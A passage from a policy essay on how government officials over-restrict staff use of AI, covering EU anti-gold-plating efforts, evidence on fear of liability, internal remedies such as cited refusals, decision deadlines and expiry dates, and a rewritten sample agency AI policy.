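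On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, including clear conditions for entry and procedures for stopping tests that could cause harm (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The proposal will probably do little for AI in the short run, because the principles aren't binding and, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the proposal covers areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover.

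### Rules against gold-plating

Governments have also tried to forbid officials from adding requirements. From 2011 the British government told departments to use "copy-out", which means copying a directive's wording into national law unless that would harm British interests. This leaves officials little room to add any. The government's 2013 review suggests that departments mostly complied.

Lord Davidson warned in 2006 against relying on copying a directive's wording into national law, because this can pass its ambiguities on to the businesses that must obey it. The same can happen with AI policy. If a department copies OMB's phrase about "appropriate" oversight, the bureau below it has to decide what is appropriate, and may be more cautious than the department would have been. Copying also rules out useful detail, such as the stricter requirements that seemed to make some EU directives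 easier to apply.

An organization can get most of the benefit by copying the mandate's clause exactly and putting its own instruction beside it, labeled as its own. Staff can then see which part OMB requires and which part their agency chose, which also makes it harder to blame OMB for the agency's choice.

After EU leaders committed in March 2026 to avoid gold-plating, the Commission promised a toolkit to help governments spot and avoid it, which it is now developing. It also wants to make more use of regulations that settle a subject completely, so that governments have nothing to add. To gather cases, it surveyed businesses until 15 September. The *EU Survey for Stakeholders on Gold-plating* (2026) counts strict interpretations of EU definitions as one type of gold-plating, alongside stricter norms, extra procedures and heavier enforcement. Strict interpretation comes close to overinterpretation,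 because an official can read a definition strictly without adding anything to the law.

The survey will probably give the toolkit a one-sided basis, because it asks businesses how much staff time and money a stricter rule takes and whether they lost contracts, but not whom the rule protects. A company could report a safety check as a burden without being asked how many accidents it prevents. Respondents also choose their own cases, and most of the accusations in the British and Dutch inquiries didn't hold up. The Commission also asks whether another country applies the same law in a less burdensome way. That question is well worth copying for AI rules because it gives a real comparison instead of an imagined one.

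### Why a clearer rule may not calm anyone

All these remedies assume that officials relax when the rule becomes clearer or the risk smaller, but evidence from medicine gives reason to doubt that. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits Are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier et al., 2010) compared doctors' answers in a 2008 national survey with objective measures of legal risk in their states, such as the price of malpractice insurance. Doctors were very worried about being sued even in states where the risk was low. Their concern differed only modestly between states that had made suing harder and states that hadn't.

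The study compared states at one time, so it can't show how any doctor's fear changed after a reform. States may also have passed reforms because their doctors were unusually frightened, which would hide some of the effect. The study also measured fear rather than behavior, and some studies of spending and testing found that doctors did change what they ordered when the legal risk changed.

Even so, OMB shouldn't expect a better definition to be enough. A compliance officer who has seen a colleague blamed for a data leak will still remember it after the wording improves. Several agencies kept blocking ChatGPT after Biden's order discouraged broad bans. Clarifying a rule also doesn't change copies of the old text, such as the state laws that kept the opioid guideline's original numbers. Organizations have to change their internal rules too, and how they treat the people who apply them.

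### Remedies inside the organization

Nobody seems to have tested the following remedies on AI rules in a controlled way, so the evidence for them is indirect.

**An approved tool in place of a bare ban.** As the earlier calculation showed, an approved tool can beat both a ban and free use if it is much safer than what staff would otherwise choose. This fails if the tool is so poor that staff keep using AI on their phones. Organizations can also use the approval as an excuse to ban every other tool, which prevents staff from comparing the approved one with a better one.

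**Requiring refusals to cite a clause** makes officials read the mandate. If no clause exists, the official can still refuse, but must call it the agency's own choice and give a reason. Having to write that reason also makes refusing slightly less comfortable. In the earlier example, the official gained 2 from a successful trial and lost 500 from an incident. If the official loses 4 by writing a reasoned refusal, the highest risk they will accept rises from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, because (2 + 4) ÷ 500 is 0.012. They will now approve the trial with a 1 percent risk that they used to refuse. The new limit is still well below the agency's own, so the change is unlikely to let through much that the agency should fear. Officials can defeat the requirement by citing the same vague clause every time, or by never answering.

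**Deadlines for decisions.** A deadline keeps an unanswered request from being refused by default. EU law on services goes further and generally treats an application for authorization as granted if the authority doesn't answer in time. That rule could suit a request to try a drafting tool on public documents, but it would be reckless for a high-impact use, where an unanswered request should go to a more senior official instead.

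Deadlines can also rush people. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the US just before a review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The US Food and Drug Administration disputed some of their data. An office that must answer requests in ten days needs enough staff to read them, or it will approve and refuse them unread.

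**One named person should be able to accept risk.** When one person decides, the highest of five cautious estimates no longer prevails automatically. But naming someone isn't enough. Federal security rules already let a senior official accept a system's risk in writing, yet Pahlka still describes teams that have to implement every control. The person should answer for the program's results as well as its incidents, as the head of a benefits office does and a compliance officer usually doesn't. It also helps if a superior agrees beforehand to defend reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Because an enthusiast might approve everything, the security lead should be able to record an objection, and nobody should be able to waive a legal duty.

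An agency could follow the example of Britain's Myth Busters panel by having someone outside the office that refused a request hear appeals, and by publishing each answer without names. Published answers help people who never appeal. Many staff won't appeal because they will need the same official's help again, so they should also be able to ask anonymously whether a use of AI is allowed.

**Expiry dates.** A rule that lapses unless someone renews it can't outlive its mandate by accident. The Commission plans to use expiry clauses in EU law where appropriate, together with well-timed evaluations. Without an evaluation, renewal becomes a formality. But losing a safeguard because the person responsible was on leave is worse than renewing a rule needlessly. The rule on sensitive data should therefore stay in force until the organization replaces it, and only the restrictions built around it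 should expire.

### One rule, rewritten

The internal rule in the left-hand column is an invented example for a US agency that M-25-21 covers. Each line resembles a restriction that officials could easily write.

| Old line | New line | What staff can now do | Safeguard that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB policy prohibits artificial intelligence and automated tools in agency work. | M-25-21 permits AI. Staff may use the tools on the approved list. This policy uses OMB's definition of AI. | Draft letters with an approved chatbot; run spreadsheet macros without asking | Tools off the list still need approval |
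| Staff may not enter agency data into any AI tool. | Staff and contractors may not put non-public data into any system that the agency hasn't cleared for it, on any device. | Summarize published reports; use case files in a cleared tool | The protection of non-public data, which now also covers phones and contractors |
| Nobody may test a tool before approval. | Staff may test tools on public or invented data, on a machine from the security office. A pilot of a high-impact use needs the chief AI officer's certification. | Compare two translation services before buying one | Outside a certified pilot, no test decides a real case |
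| Every use needs approval from the IT, legal, privacy and AI offices. | The program head approves uses that aren't high-impact, after any security and privacy checks the law requires. High-impact uses follow OMB's minimum practices. | Start a low-risk trial with one approval | The legal checks, and all seven practices for high-impact uses |
| The IT office may deny requests at its discretion. | A refusal cites a clause, or gives the agency's own reason. Requests unanswered after ten working days go to the deputy director, who also hears appeals. | Challenge a refusal, and plan around a date | The office can still refuse |
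| A supervisor must review all AI output. | Whoever uses the output checks it and answers for it. Supervisors check a sample. | Send a routine letter without waiting for a supervisor | A person checks everything that goes out |
| Violations will lead to discipline. | The agency doesn't discipline staff for honest mistakes that they report promptly. | Report a leak while there is time to contain it | Discipline for deliberate or concealed breaches |
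| This policy applies until further notice. | This policy expires on 31 December 2027, except the rule on non-public data, which stays until the agency replaces it. | Expect a fresh decision on a known date | The data rule has no gap |

The new policy is longer than the old one but less restrictive in most respects. One exception is its data rule, which covers consultants. Under the old wording, a consultant who pasted case files into a chatbot at home could argue that the policy covered only "staff". The new policy also doesn't make it easier for a manager to rank job applicants with AI, because OMB's presumption that such a tool is high-impact still applies.

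The fourth line carries the most risk. Program heads now decide whether a use is high-impact, and they have a reason to say it isn't, because the label means more work for them. The chief AI officer should review a sample of those decisions every few months, including some for tools that nobody has complained about. If program heads are often wrong, the chief AI officer's staff should make the decisions instead, with the same ten-day limit.

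An agency without a cleared tool can't adopt the first two lines as written. It should say so and give a date, such as "we won't have a secure chatbot until March." Staff can check that reason, and it would be false to tell them that OMB prohibits chatbots. Before issuing the policy, the agency could also have ten employees read it and say what it would allow them to do in a page of short cases. If half of them think they still can't summarize a published report, the agency should rewrite the second line.
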